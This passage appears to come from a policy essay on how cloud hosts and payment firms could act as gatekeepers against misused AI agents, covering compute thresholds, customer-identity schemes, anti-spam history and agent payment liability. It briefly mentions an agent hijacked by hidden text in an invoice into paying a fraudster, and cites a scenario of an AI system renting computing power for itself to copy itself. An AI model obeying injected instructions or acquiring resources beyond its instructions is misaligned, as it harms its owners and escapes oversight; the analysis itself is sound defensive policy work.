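One way a cloud host can supply a misused agent is by renting out an ordinary server to run its harness. A server costing a few dollars a month can do this, because the harness needs little computing power. Many companies around the world rent out such servers, so an operator refused by one can have the agent running on another the same day.

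Hosts can also rent out the AI chips that run an open-weight model. The number of chips needed depends mainly on how much memory the model takes up. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, or seven H100s, which in practice means a standard server with eight. Far fewer companies rent out these chips than ordinary servers.

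An operator can run the model on one company's chips and the harness on another company's ordinary server, perhaps in another country. The company with the chips then sees encrypted text going in and out. The attack comes from the ordinary server, so victims will complain to the company that owns it. Most proposals for regulating cloud hosts, however, concern the chips.

### What a host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses published privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers to examine what hosts of AI chips know about their customers. The last column of this table applies the paper's findings to agents.

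| Information | Can the customer disguise it? | What it reveals about a misused agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Often | Whom to look for, if the details are genuine |
| Type of hardware and hours rented | Hardly at all | How large a model the customer could run |
| Power use, chip activity and traffic between machines | Partly, but the work runs more slowly | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one |
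| The customer's code and data | The host doesn't normally look | What the agent is doing |

Researchers have trained software to recognise types of computing work from technical records alone. In one case it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial host would face. They add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

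Detecting misuse is harder than making the classifier accurate. Even with a perfect classifier, the host would learn only that a customer was running a model, because an agent breaking into a hospital's network can put much the same load on the chips as one answering the hospital's email.

The host of the ordinary server has better evidence. A machine that tries to log in to thousands of unrelated computers stands out even if the host can't read its messages, although it might belong to a security tester. When a victim complains, the host can match the address and time of the attack to an account. The host's staff can inspect a fake shop's public pages without seeing confidential data, but the pages may look genuine until the first customers report that their orders never arrived.

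Some hosts sell "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to keep a customer's data secret even from the host. Heim and colleagues hope this technology will eventually let customers prove facts about their work, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing the rest. That could help a regulator check an AI developer's claims, but it would help much less against criminals, because they can give harmful instructions to an ordinary model.

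### Why compute thresholds miss agents

Regulators who want to find powerful AI systems have usually looked for customers who use a lot of computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, told the Commerce Department to make American hosts report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Heim and colleagues estimate that this would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. At the same rate, a server with eight of the chips would need more than a thousand years.

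Export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates how fast a chip can calculate. An H100 scores about 15,800. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, that let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence because such amounts posed no significant risk to national security. A November 2026 rule lets a data centre supply up to 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies without triggering a licence requirement.

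| Threshold | Rough equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| 2023 order: training a model with 10²⁶ calculations | 60,000 for 90 days |
| 2025 rule: small orders exempt from a licence | 1,700 a year for each buyer |
| 2026 rule: computing power supplied to certain foreign companies | 760 |
| One agent running an open-weight model | 1 to 8 |

These thresholds exclude smaller models by design. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about hacking and biochemical weapons. They set their threshold well above those models because covering every model would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use.

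Lowering the threshold to eight chips would cover university laboratories, start-ups and hospitals but still miss every operator who rents an ordinary server and uses somebody else's model. The amount of computing power is also poor evidence of intent, since a fraudster may need less of it than a company designing drugs. A threshold could catch someone running hundreds of malicious agents at once, but that customer would look like any medium-sized software company.

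### Proposals to identify cloud customers

The American effort to identify cloud customers began as a response to hacking rather than AI. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud hosts verify and record the identity of foreign account holders. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, which made their attacks look domestic, and abandoning them before investigators could respond. The order covered ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so it is better suited to the misuse of agents than much of the later policy.

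Nearly three years later, Egan and Heim found that American hosts still had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. They proposed a scheme modelled on banking, for customers using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models:

1. The host tracks each customer's total use, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
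2. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the host identifies the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and checks the details against official registers.
3. The customer explains in general terms what the computing power is for, and the host watches for use that doesn't fit.
4. The host keeps records and reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government.

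Customers might split a large project among several accounts or hosts to stay below the threshold, much as money launderers split cash deposits. Egan and Heim therefore want hosts to share information, which may require an exception to competition law. Private set intersection would let two hosts identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Hosts could also use it to spot an operator whom another host had banned.

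The scheme leaves out customers who only run models, as most agent operators do. But Egan and Heim also suggest combining it with the 2021 order. All customers would then face a light check, which is the part that could affect misused agents, and only the largest would face a thorough one.

The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would have required American hosts and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and to report those training very large models. A host could have sought an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. Against misuse of agents, the exemption was arguably better than the rule, because it rewarded hosts for monitoring what customers did as well as recording who they were.

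The idea of checking every foreign customer had already drawn criticism. Heim and colleagues, citing a 2023 report by a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, summarise the objections that the checks would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make American hosts less competitive. A host would also have to examine its domestic customers to find out which customers were foreign, and a hacker with a stolen American identity would pass.

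The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order. The revocation removed the instruction to report large training runs but left Trump's 2021 order in place.

While the draft was still under discussion, Heim and colleagues described a broader set of ways hosts could help regulators. A host can secure its customers' models against theft, keep records, verify what customers tell the government, and enforce the rules by cutting off access. They compare hosts to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

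Record-keeping is the easiest of these roles to extend to misused agents. Hosts already collect most of the data for billing, and they can keep it without judging anyone's intentions. The records would be useful mainly after an attack, just as bank reports are useful mainly to tax investigators who already have a suspect. Enforcement is harder. Heim and colleagues give the example of disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, but conclude that a host can't yet identify a dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data.

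Identity checks might also matter if an agent exceeded its instructions. Egan and Heim note in a footnote that an AI system could try to acquire computing power for itself, for instance to make copies. A host that required a verified person or company behind every account would make this harder, though an agent with access to its operator's account could rent more machines in the operator's name.

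### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power wasn't an export. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions.

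The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Subsidiaries of those companies count too. The limit applies to data centres linked into a single system as well as to individual sites, so a host can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later turned over to such customers.

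Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

A liability rule based on knowledge can tempt firms not to investigate. Export law reduces that temptation by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness. The new rule goes further. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule directs data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. BIS had already made customer checks one of the conditions for considering certain chip sales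 to China case by case in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie.

The rule will do little directly against misuse. It depends on where a customer is based and how much computing power is involved, and most misused agents wouldn't meet either test. An extortion gang in a country without an embargo could rent as many chips as it liked. A Chinese hacking group that needed eight chips would be far below the limit, although the rule appears to count all such customers together, so a host close to the limit might turn the group away. The Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude through Anthropic, so it didn't need to rent chips.

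Its indirect effects could be larger. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. If these companies have less computing power for training, their models may fall further behind, which would give defenders more time. Hosts will also build records of who owns their large customers, but these records won't identify an attacker who is a customer's employee, someone using a stolen password, or one of the customer's own customers.

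### Lessons from spam and malware

Hosts and internet providers have dealt with other kinds of automated abuse for decades. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) used the origins of spam email to locate infected computers and found about half of them on the networks of 50 internet providers. A regulator could therefore address much of the problem through a few dozen companies.

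The hosts with the most abuse are not necessarily the most careless. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) compared the number of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, at 45,358 hosting providers. Structural factors such as the provider's size explained 84 per cent of the variation. Fining the hosts with the most malicious agents would therefore mostly punish the largest ones. It would be fairer to judge hosts by how quickly they respond to good complaints.

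In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether complaints speed up the cleanup of websites that spread malware. They sent detailed reports about some sites, brief reports about others and none about the rest. Within a day, 32 per cent of the sites with detailed reports were clean, compared with 13 per cent of those with no report. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 per cent. Sites with brief reports fared about the same as those with no report.

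A law on AI agents could easily use this result by giving victims a standard form that asks for the addresses, times and technical evidence a host needs. Slow responses would still be a problem. Two-thirds of the sites in the best group were still infected after a day, and an agent could finish many break-ins in that time.

Complaints also don't work on a "bulletproof" host, which knowingly serves criminals and ignores reports about them. McColo, a Californian host, housed the machines that controlled several of the largest spam networks. In November 2008, after a journalist presented evidence of this, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost immediately, but returned to its earlier level within about four months.

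Later bulletproof hosts were harder to isolate. Dutch police shut down one called MaxiDed in 2018 and seized its records, which Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Platforms in Everything*. MaxiDed had become a marketplace for servers from hundreds of legitimate hosts, so losing any one of them would have made little difference. But its profit margins were very thin, which suggests that even a small rise in costs could threaten such a business. Requiring ordinary hosts to investigate resellers that attract many complaints could raise those costs, even if the hosts didn't identify every criminal.

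Governments have recently turned to sanctions, which prohibit others from doing business with a host. The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian bulletproof host, in July 2025. Aeza moved some of its network to a British company, which the United States and Britain sanctioned in November. The EU sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, in May 2025, but the security firm Recorded Future found that it had started moving its resources to related companies beforehand. When the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025, Dutch police seized 127 of its servers at about the same time, which took them out of use. Sanctions alone left Aeza and Stark Industries time to rebrand.

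Similar measures would probably achieve less against agents than they did in these cases. Moving control servers disrupts a spam network because it needs them every day, but an agent that can break into an organisation in ninety minutes needs a server only for an afternoon.

### Stopping an agent without shutting out everyone else

A model API provider can refuse a single request, but a host usually has to act on a whole machine or account. This does limited damage if the customer is the wrongdoer. But if the customer is a software company whose clients build agents, closing its account to stop one client will cut off all the others. One server may also hold hundreds of small businesses' websites, and shutting it down would take them all offline. Curl and Rozenshtein say that in AI policy generally, interventions further up the supply chain are blunter.

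Short of a full shutdown, a host can block a machine's outgoing connections while leaving its data intact, or give a reseller an hour to remove the client responsible. Heim and colleagues suggest slowing a customer's work or reducing its computing power while the host investigates. Copying the machine's disk before deleting anything would preserve evidence for the police and let an honest customer recover quickly. A legal duty should require the narrowest measure that stops the attack, and allow a full shutdown only if narrower measures fail.

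Hosts will still be tempted to drop risky customers. In the 2004 version of their paper on internet providers, Lichtman and Posner reply to Hamdani that this is no reason to reduce liability. They point out that restaurants benefit neighbouring shops by drawing crowds, yet nobody would relax the health code to keep more restaurants open. They argue that if the public gains from having more people online, the government should subsidise customers who would otherwise lose access. The argument is sound, but a general subsidy, unlike a payment for each investigation, wouldn't make a host look into a suspicious customer worth $5 a month.

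### Foreign hosts, hijacked machines and home computers

An operator refused by American hosts can rent a server abroad. The November 2026 rule gives the American government one way to influence foreign hosts, because they must follow American conditions to get advanced American chips. The government can also press the hosts' home countries, which Stan reports may face import restrictions or new licence requirements if they tolerate evasion. A government could use the same pressure to make foreign hosts respond to reports of attacks. This wouldn't work on a company that rents out only ordinary servers, and an agent needs only an ordinary server if its model runs elsewhere.

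Some operators will break into a company's cloud account and run the agent there instead of renting a server, as the ShinyHunters affiliates might have done after taking over a victim's systems. Identity checks don't help here, just as they don't with stolen API keys. A sudden change in use is much better evidence, such as a dental practice's server starting to probe hospitals. The host should warn the customer and isolate the machine, as Lichtman and Posner recommended for home computers with viruses.

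A duty on cloud hosts would not cover agents that an operator runs on a home computer. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. The operator's internet provider might notice an attack but would know nothing about the model. But home equipment limits the operator to smaller models and fewer agents at once, so a duty on hosts could still reduce the scale of misuse.

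### Privacy, trade and what to require

Customers trust hosts with medical records, unreleased products and private messages. Egan and Heim expect a backlash from the industry if regulation requires hosts to look at such data. They cite the 2016 dispute in which Apple resisted the FBI's demand for help unlocking an iPhone. Their scheme relies on billing records and other technical data, so hosts would not have to look at customers' content. Heim and colleagues add that the scheme would affect only a few large companies, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals.

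That reply is weaker when the purpose is to catch misused agents. Any check that covered an operator renting one cheap server would also cover journalists, dissidents and people who prefer not to hand over a passport. It would also create a large store of identity documents for criminals to steal. The benefit would be modest, since professional criminals can obtain verified accounts. Hosts should therefore verify small customers only after signs of abuse. They should also keep basic connection and payment records for a fixed period and let the police search them with a warrant.

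The trade objection is that customers who value privacy will move to countries with looser rules, taking business and evidence with them. Egan and Heim accept that the United States can't regulate the market alone for long. They propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, and note that American companies own most of the world's large data centres. This ownership gives the US government more influence over chips than over cheap servers. Requiring hosts to act on detailed reports of attacks should drive away fewer honest customers than universal identity checks would, because most honest customers would never notice the requirement.

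Such a duty should apply to hosts of ordinary servers as well as hosts of AI chips, whatever the size of the customer. It would require a contact point staffed day and night, a response within an hour or so to well-documented reports of an attack in progress, and a quick appeal for customers cut off by mistake. Small hosts could share a contact point to reduce the cost. Penalties should fall on hosts that repeatedly ignore well-documented reports. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely neglected their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

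## Payment rails

An operator can replace a lost server the same day but usually needs much longer to find a new way to take card payments, and a fake shop earns nothing in the meantime. That makes payment firms the most promising gatekeepers against fraud.

A payment rail is a system for moving money, such as a card network or a bank-transfer system. The firm that pays out a fake shop's takings can act as a gatekeeper by closing the shop's account. When a customer's agent pays a fraudster by mistake, the customer's bank has the different job of working out whether the customer wanted the payment. The earlier example of the invoice with hidden text involves both jobs, because the small business's bank sends the money and the fraudster's bank receives it.

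### How a card payment reaches the seller

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe at least five parties to every Visa or Mastercard payment: the cardholder, the merchant, a bank for each of them, and the card network that connects the banks. The cardholder's bank is the issuer and the merchant's bank is the acquirer. An online payment works like this:

1. The shopper types in a card number, and the merchant sends it to the acquirer with the price.
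2. The acquirer asks the issuer, through the card network, to authorise the payment.
3. The issuer approves or declines it, using facts such as the amount, the merchant's country and a code for the merchant's line of business.
4. About a day later, the issuer sends the money to the acquirer for the merchant.

An issuer that declines a payment protects only its own cardholder, while an acquirer that closes a merchant's account stops every sale through it. Many small merchants never deal with an acquirer directly, because a payment processor signs them up and handles their transactions under its own agreement with a bank. The card network doesn't usually deal with merchants, but it sets the rules for acquirers and can fine them or bar them from opening merchant accounts.

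A cardholder whose goods never arrive can ask the issuer to reverse the payment, often many months later. In this reversal, called a chargeback, the issuer takes the money back from the acquirer (the bank that admitted the merchant), which takes it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss. The card networks' contracts therefore create something close to strict liability for the acquirer.

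Suppose a fake shop takes $100,000 in its first month, the acquirer keeps a 2 per cent fee and pays out the rest at once, and every buyer later gets a chargeback. The acquirer loses $98,000, as much as it would earn in fees in a month from 49 honest shops of the same size. Because of this risk, some banks refuse whole lines of business, such as online pharmacies and pornography, while others accept them on harsher terms. McCoy and colleagues found that a high-risk merchant might pay fees of 10 per cent or more, and that the provider commonly held back another 10 per cent of revenue for 90 to 180 days.

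A holdback works like a deposit, because it gives an otherwise judgment-proof merchant something to lose. But 10 per cent is far too little to cover the refunds when a shop never delivers anything. Paying a new shop only after its first customers have had time to receive their orders would protect the acquirer much better, but it would leave an honest shop waiting weeks for money it needs to buy stock.

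This table applies the four questions about gatekeepers to the main kinds of payment firm. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar per token.

| Firm | What it can see | What it can stop | Where a refused wrongdoer can go | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer or processor | The merchant's identity, sales, refunds and chargebacks | All card sales through the account | Another acquirer, or somebody else's merchant account | An honest shop can't take cards |
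| Card network | Disputes across many banks | An acquirer's access to the network | Bank transfers or cryptocurrency | A whole line of business may lose card payments |
| Payer's bank | The customer's usual spending | One customer's payment | Another victim | A delayed or missed payment |
| Payee's bank | Money arriving and quickly leaving | Withdrawals from the account | An account at another bank | A person or business loses access to its money |
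| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers between addresses, but often not who owns them | Use of its tokens at a particular address | Another cryptocurrency | An innocent holder's tokens are frozen |

### The banks behind the spam

The best evidence that payments are a choke point comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam emails through to the sale. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and grouped those selling medicines, counterfeit software and replica luxury goods into 45 sales operations. They then attempted 120 purchases from these operations, of which 76 were authorised. They used a special card for each order so that the issuer could tell them which bank received the money.

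Three banks handled payments for the sites behind more than 95 per cent of the spam for these goods. One of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for over 60 per cent. The percentages measure the volume of spam, not sales. Levchenko and colleagues assumed that each operation used the same bank for all its sites, and their test orders supported this with two small exceptions.

Web hosting and domain names were also fairly concentrated. A single registrar had registered almost 40 per cent of the domains. But a spammer could buy another domain for under a dollar and rent a new server for about $30 a month. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find anyone willing to provide a working merchant account in less than five days, and opening the spammer's own bank account could take weeks. They kept placing orders for another four months, during which many operations switched banks, but only one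 bank was new to the study.

"Click Trajectories," a 2011 study of spam, proposed that American card issuers refuse certain online payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could use test purchases to update the list of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones. Restrictions on American cardholders' payments to gambling sites had already set a precedent.

### What happened when banks cut sellers off

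The card networks and the owners of counterfeited brands soon tested a version of this idea. A brand owner would buy from a site, identify the merchant account and complain to the card network, which would tell the acquirer to act or face a fine. In June 2011, Visa had also classed online pharmacies as high risk and required banks taking on new merchants of this kind to have $100 million in capital.

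McCoy and colleagues studied the results by placing orders with 25 pharmaceutical and 15 software operations over two years. Of their 676 attempts, 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. A merchant account that drew a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table compares what happened after accounts with and without complaints went out of use.

| What the seller did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
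|---|---|---|
| Took payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Took payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Completed no further sale to the researchers | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually drove sellers to another bank rather than stopping them altogether. A seller still lost sales while it looked for a new bank, and it probably forfeited the money the old bank was holding, which could exceed $1 million.

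Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints led to no further sale, compared with 4 of 32 among pharmacies. These numbers are small, and brand owners didn't choose their targets at random, but other evidence supports the difference. One large software company had pursued every seller of its counterfeits and every new account they opened, so banks had no reason to accept those sellers as customers. In late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum for the trade wrote that all the software operations had closed. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacy business was larger and more profitable.

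The sellers that survived adapted. Some pharmacies asked new customers for photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, but this also drove real customers away. One marketer complained that only about 10 per cent of orders went through. Two software operations stopped selling the complaining company's products. Other sellers disguised their business. At the start of the study, close to 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the correct business code, but by the last two months nearly 70 per cent carried a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery store. One software seller ran its sales through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

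### From spam to fake shops

Complaints from defrauded shoppers could make this kind of enforcement cheaper by replacing test orders. Each victim's bank already knows which acquirer received the money. If these banks pooled their complaints about non-delivery, a card network could detect a fake shop after a few dozen victims, even if each bank had only one.

Acting quickly matters more against fake shops than it did against the spam pharmacies, most of which did send the goods. Of the 56 orders that Levchenko and colleagues paid for, 49 arrived. A business like that needs a lasting merchant account, so losing one after 30 days hurts. A fake shop can take orders for two weeks and vanish before most buyers complain. An operator could also have agents apply for dozens of accounts in the names of shell companies and answer worried customers with invented delivery dates. Sellers of fake antivirus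 software similarly refunded just enough customers to keep their chargeback rates below the level that would trigger an investigation, according to research that McCoy and colleagues cite.

Much of this enforcement needed no new law because acquirers already had strong private incentives to act, and the card networks added fines. But software companies could afford to pursue every seller, while a shopper who has recovered £80 from the bank has little reason to do more. A law could fill this gap by obliging issuers to pass on the evidence and card networks to act on it within days.

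Private enforcement also offers little protection to merchants. Mastercard runs a database called MATCH, in which acquirers list merchants they have dropped for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. A listing normally lasts five years and can make it very hard to open another account. A shop listed because its supplier failed to deliver may go out of business. Any law that strengthens these systems should entitle merchants to the reasons for a closure and a quick appeal, and limit how long a bank may hold their money.

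### Britain's experiment with bank transfers

Card rules don't help the victim of an authorised push payment (APP) scam, who pays by bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims when both accounts are in the UK. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the reimbursement equally, up to £85,000 per claim. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

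Making the receiving bank pay was the important change for gatekeeping, because it had opened the account the fraudster used. Some firms had been far more careless than others. Plenitude Consulting reports that in the first half of 2024, before the scheme began, smaller payment firms received fraudulent money at 41 times the rate of the 14 largest banking groups. Purchase scams, which include fake shops, made up 73 per cent of cases.

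Early results are encouraging. The regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that firms reimbursed £316 million in the first 18 months, 88 per cent of the money lost in cases the scheme covers. An independent evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, found that scam losses over the UK's main instant-transfer system fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) adds that cases fell by about 35,000 and that the firms with the worst records improved most.

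The evaluation also found no sign that payment firms had left the market, or that customers had become much less careful now that someone else would pay. Lichtman and Posner took the danger of careless customers seriously when they proposed making internet providers liable. The British experience suggests that this danger is manageable, at least when a scam still takes up the victim's time and causes distress.

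The scheme probably didn't cause the whole fall. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) calls it a significant driver of banks' efforts, but not the only one. The evaluation covers one year, and Frontier Economics caution that victims had not yet reported many of the longer-running scams when the data were collected.

More recent figures look worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that UK Finance recorded £316 million of APP losses in the first half of 2026, up 22 per cent on a year earlier. (The match with the £316 million reimbursed is a coincidence.) These figures are not directly comparable with the evaluation's because, as the PSR explains, the evaluation dates each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. But the rise could also mean that fraudsters have adapted,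 as the regulator warns.

Fraudsters can also move to payments the scheme doesn't cover, such as international transfers. Victims recover only about 65 per cent of all APP losses, up from 54 per cent before the scheme. The regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

Liability could have led British banks to block far too many payments, but since October 2024 a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours while it investigates. A delay harms an honest customer much less than a refusal, and a phone call is easily worth the bank's time if it avoids a £5,000 reimbursement. The model API provider in the earlier worked example had no such reason to investigate, since the customer was worth only $100.

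### Europe's narrower rule and the platforms' share

The European Union has chosen a narrower rule. In November 2025, negotiators for its member states and Parliament agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. Under the agreed text, a payment firm must refund a customer who was tricked by someone impersonating the firm, if the customer reports the fraud to the police. The firm must also check that the payee's name matches the account number, and it bears the loss if it fails to take the required precautions against fraud. A shopper who authorises a transfer to a fake shop would often get no refund if the bank had taken those precautions.

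The European deal goes further than the British scheme on technology companies. A platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it must compensate the payment firm that refunded the victim. This is liability on notice, and banks are well placed to give the notice because they hear from victims early and have good reason to document complaints if they expect to recover their money. The rule does nothing for victims who pay before anyone has told the platform, and it gives the platform little reason to search for fraud itself.

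British banks have no similar claim against platforms. Business Quarter reports that UK Finance wants stronger duties on technology and telecoms companies, and the PSR plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims. The scale of fraud is one reason for this pressure. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that more than 10 per cent of Ireland's population said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9 per cent in 2019.

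### Proving that a person authorised an agent

Banks designed their fraud checks for people, who have habits and can answer a phone call. An agent may buy from an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning because it found the lowest price there. As PYMNTS notes in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the bank may see what an agent spent but not what its owner authorised.

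Payment companies are trying to close this gap with "know your agent" schemes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. A purchase made while the owner is away works roughly as follows:

1. The owner sets limits, such as running shoes for under £100, and signs them with a key stored on a phone.
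2. The agent finds a pair, and the shop signs a list of the goods and the price.
3. The agent presents both documents, so the shop can check that the purchase is within the limits.
4. The card network and the issuer learn that an agent made the purchase and that no human was present.

If the owner is present, they sign the final basket instead. In either case, the signed record makes disputes much easier to settle.

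The card networks' own schemes begin by approving the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers approved agents and gives each one a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within set limits, so a thief who steals it can't use it elsewhere. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can distinguish them from other automated visitors. *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the Chinese payment group Ant began working with both networks in September 2026 to make such schemes recognise one another's agents.

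These schemes could prevent some hijackings. If the owner in the invoice case had authorised payments only to known suppliers at verified bank details, the payment system could have rejected the hijacked agent's payment to the fraudster. The schemes are less useful when the owner's limits are broad. An agent with permission to buy shoes anywhere can pay a fake shop £80 without breaking its instructions, and all the signatures will be genuine.

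They also do little about directed misuse, because a criminal can register an agent honestly and use it to commit fraud, just as they can open a bank account in their own name. They help mainly against stolen cards, because the issuer can check that the cardholder agreed before the network gives an agent a token.

Approval also gives payment companies power over which agents can do business. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, warns that a network's security conditions can determine who takes part in the market before any court or regulator has considered the question. It advises companies to record whether they exclude an agent for safety or for commercial reasons. A regulator relying on these schemes would want to see those records.

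### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

British law is unclear on whether an owner can recover the money when a fraudster uses a hijacked invoice to deceive their AI agent. RUSI explains that a customer can consent to payments in advance, so a bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent the job. The owner would then have to rely on the reimbursement scheme. But that scheme covers a fraudster who deceives "a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software, so the owner could lose under both sets of rules.

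American federal law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. Backbase's *AI in banking* says that under Regulation E, a customer who reports the problem within two days loses at most $50, but the potential loss grows with delay. A transfer counts as unauthorised only if somebody else starts it without the customer's authority. The protection generally doesn't apply if the customer gave that person the means of access. For example, someone who lends a friend a bank card to buy lunch can't claim a refund if the friend buys something else. Credit cards come under a different law, which also lets customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived.

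In late 2026 several large American banks tried to settle through their terms of service who is responsible for what agents do in customers' accounts. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, relays a TechCrunch report of 18 November on changes at Citi, PNC and Citizens. Under Citi's reported terms, customers who let an outside company's agent into their account are responsible for what it does, even if hackers break into the agent or steal the login details from it. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens sent customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies in October, and Wells Fargo's change took effect on 24 November, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

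These terms probably can't do everything they appear to. The federal statute behind Regulation E doesn't let customers sign away its protection. If a hacker steals a password from an agent and empties the account, the customer has a good argument that the hacker had no authority, whatever the terms say. The customer's position is weaker if the agent itself makes the payment after reading a fraudster's hidden instructions. A bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned about Perplexity's shopping agent, though that case concerned a different statute. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is now examining whether the terms unfairly shift losses to customers.

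Banks have a real problem with AI agents, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, and the bank can't inspect its instructions or test its security. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks have detected agents in customers' accounts, some attempting transactions against the banks' policies. But banks also have a commercial motive to restrict agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, notes that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Citi exempts its own agents from its new liability terms.

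Putting the whole loss on customers would remove the incentive that seems to have worked in Britain. A customer can choose a reputable agent and set sensible limits, but only the banks can spot a suspicious recipient or freeze the money after it arrives. If banks were liable for every agent, though, they would probably block them all. A better rule would make banks share the loss when a hijacked agent used a secure connection the banks had approved. It would also require them to admit any agent that met a published security standard. Customers who gave their password to an unapproved agent would keep only the protection the law already gives them.

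### Stablecoins and other ways around the banks

A fraudster who can't use cards or bank transfers can ask for cryptocurrency. Nobody can reverse such a payment through a chargeback, and the recipient may not need an account with any company.

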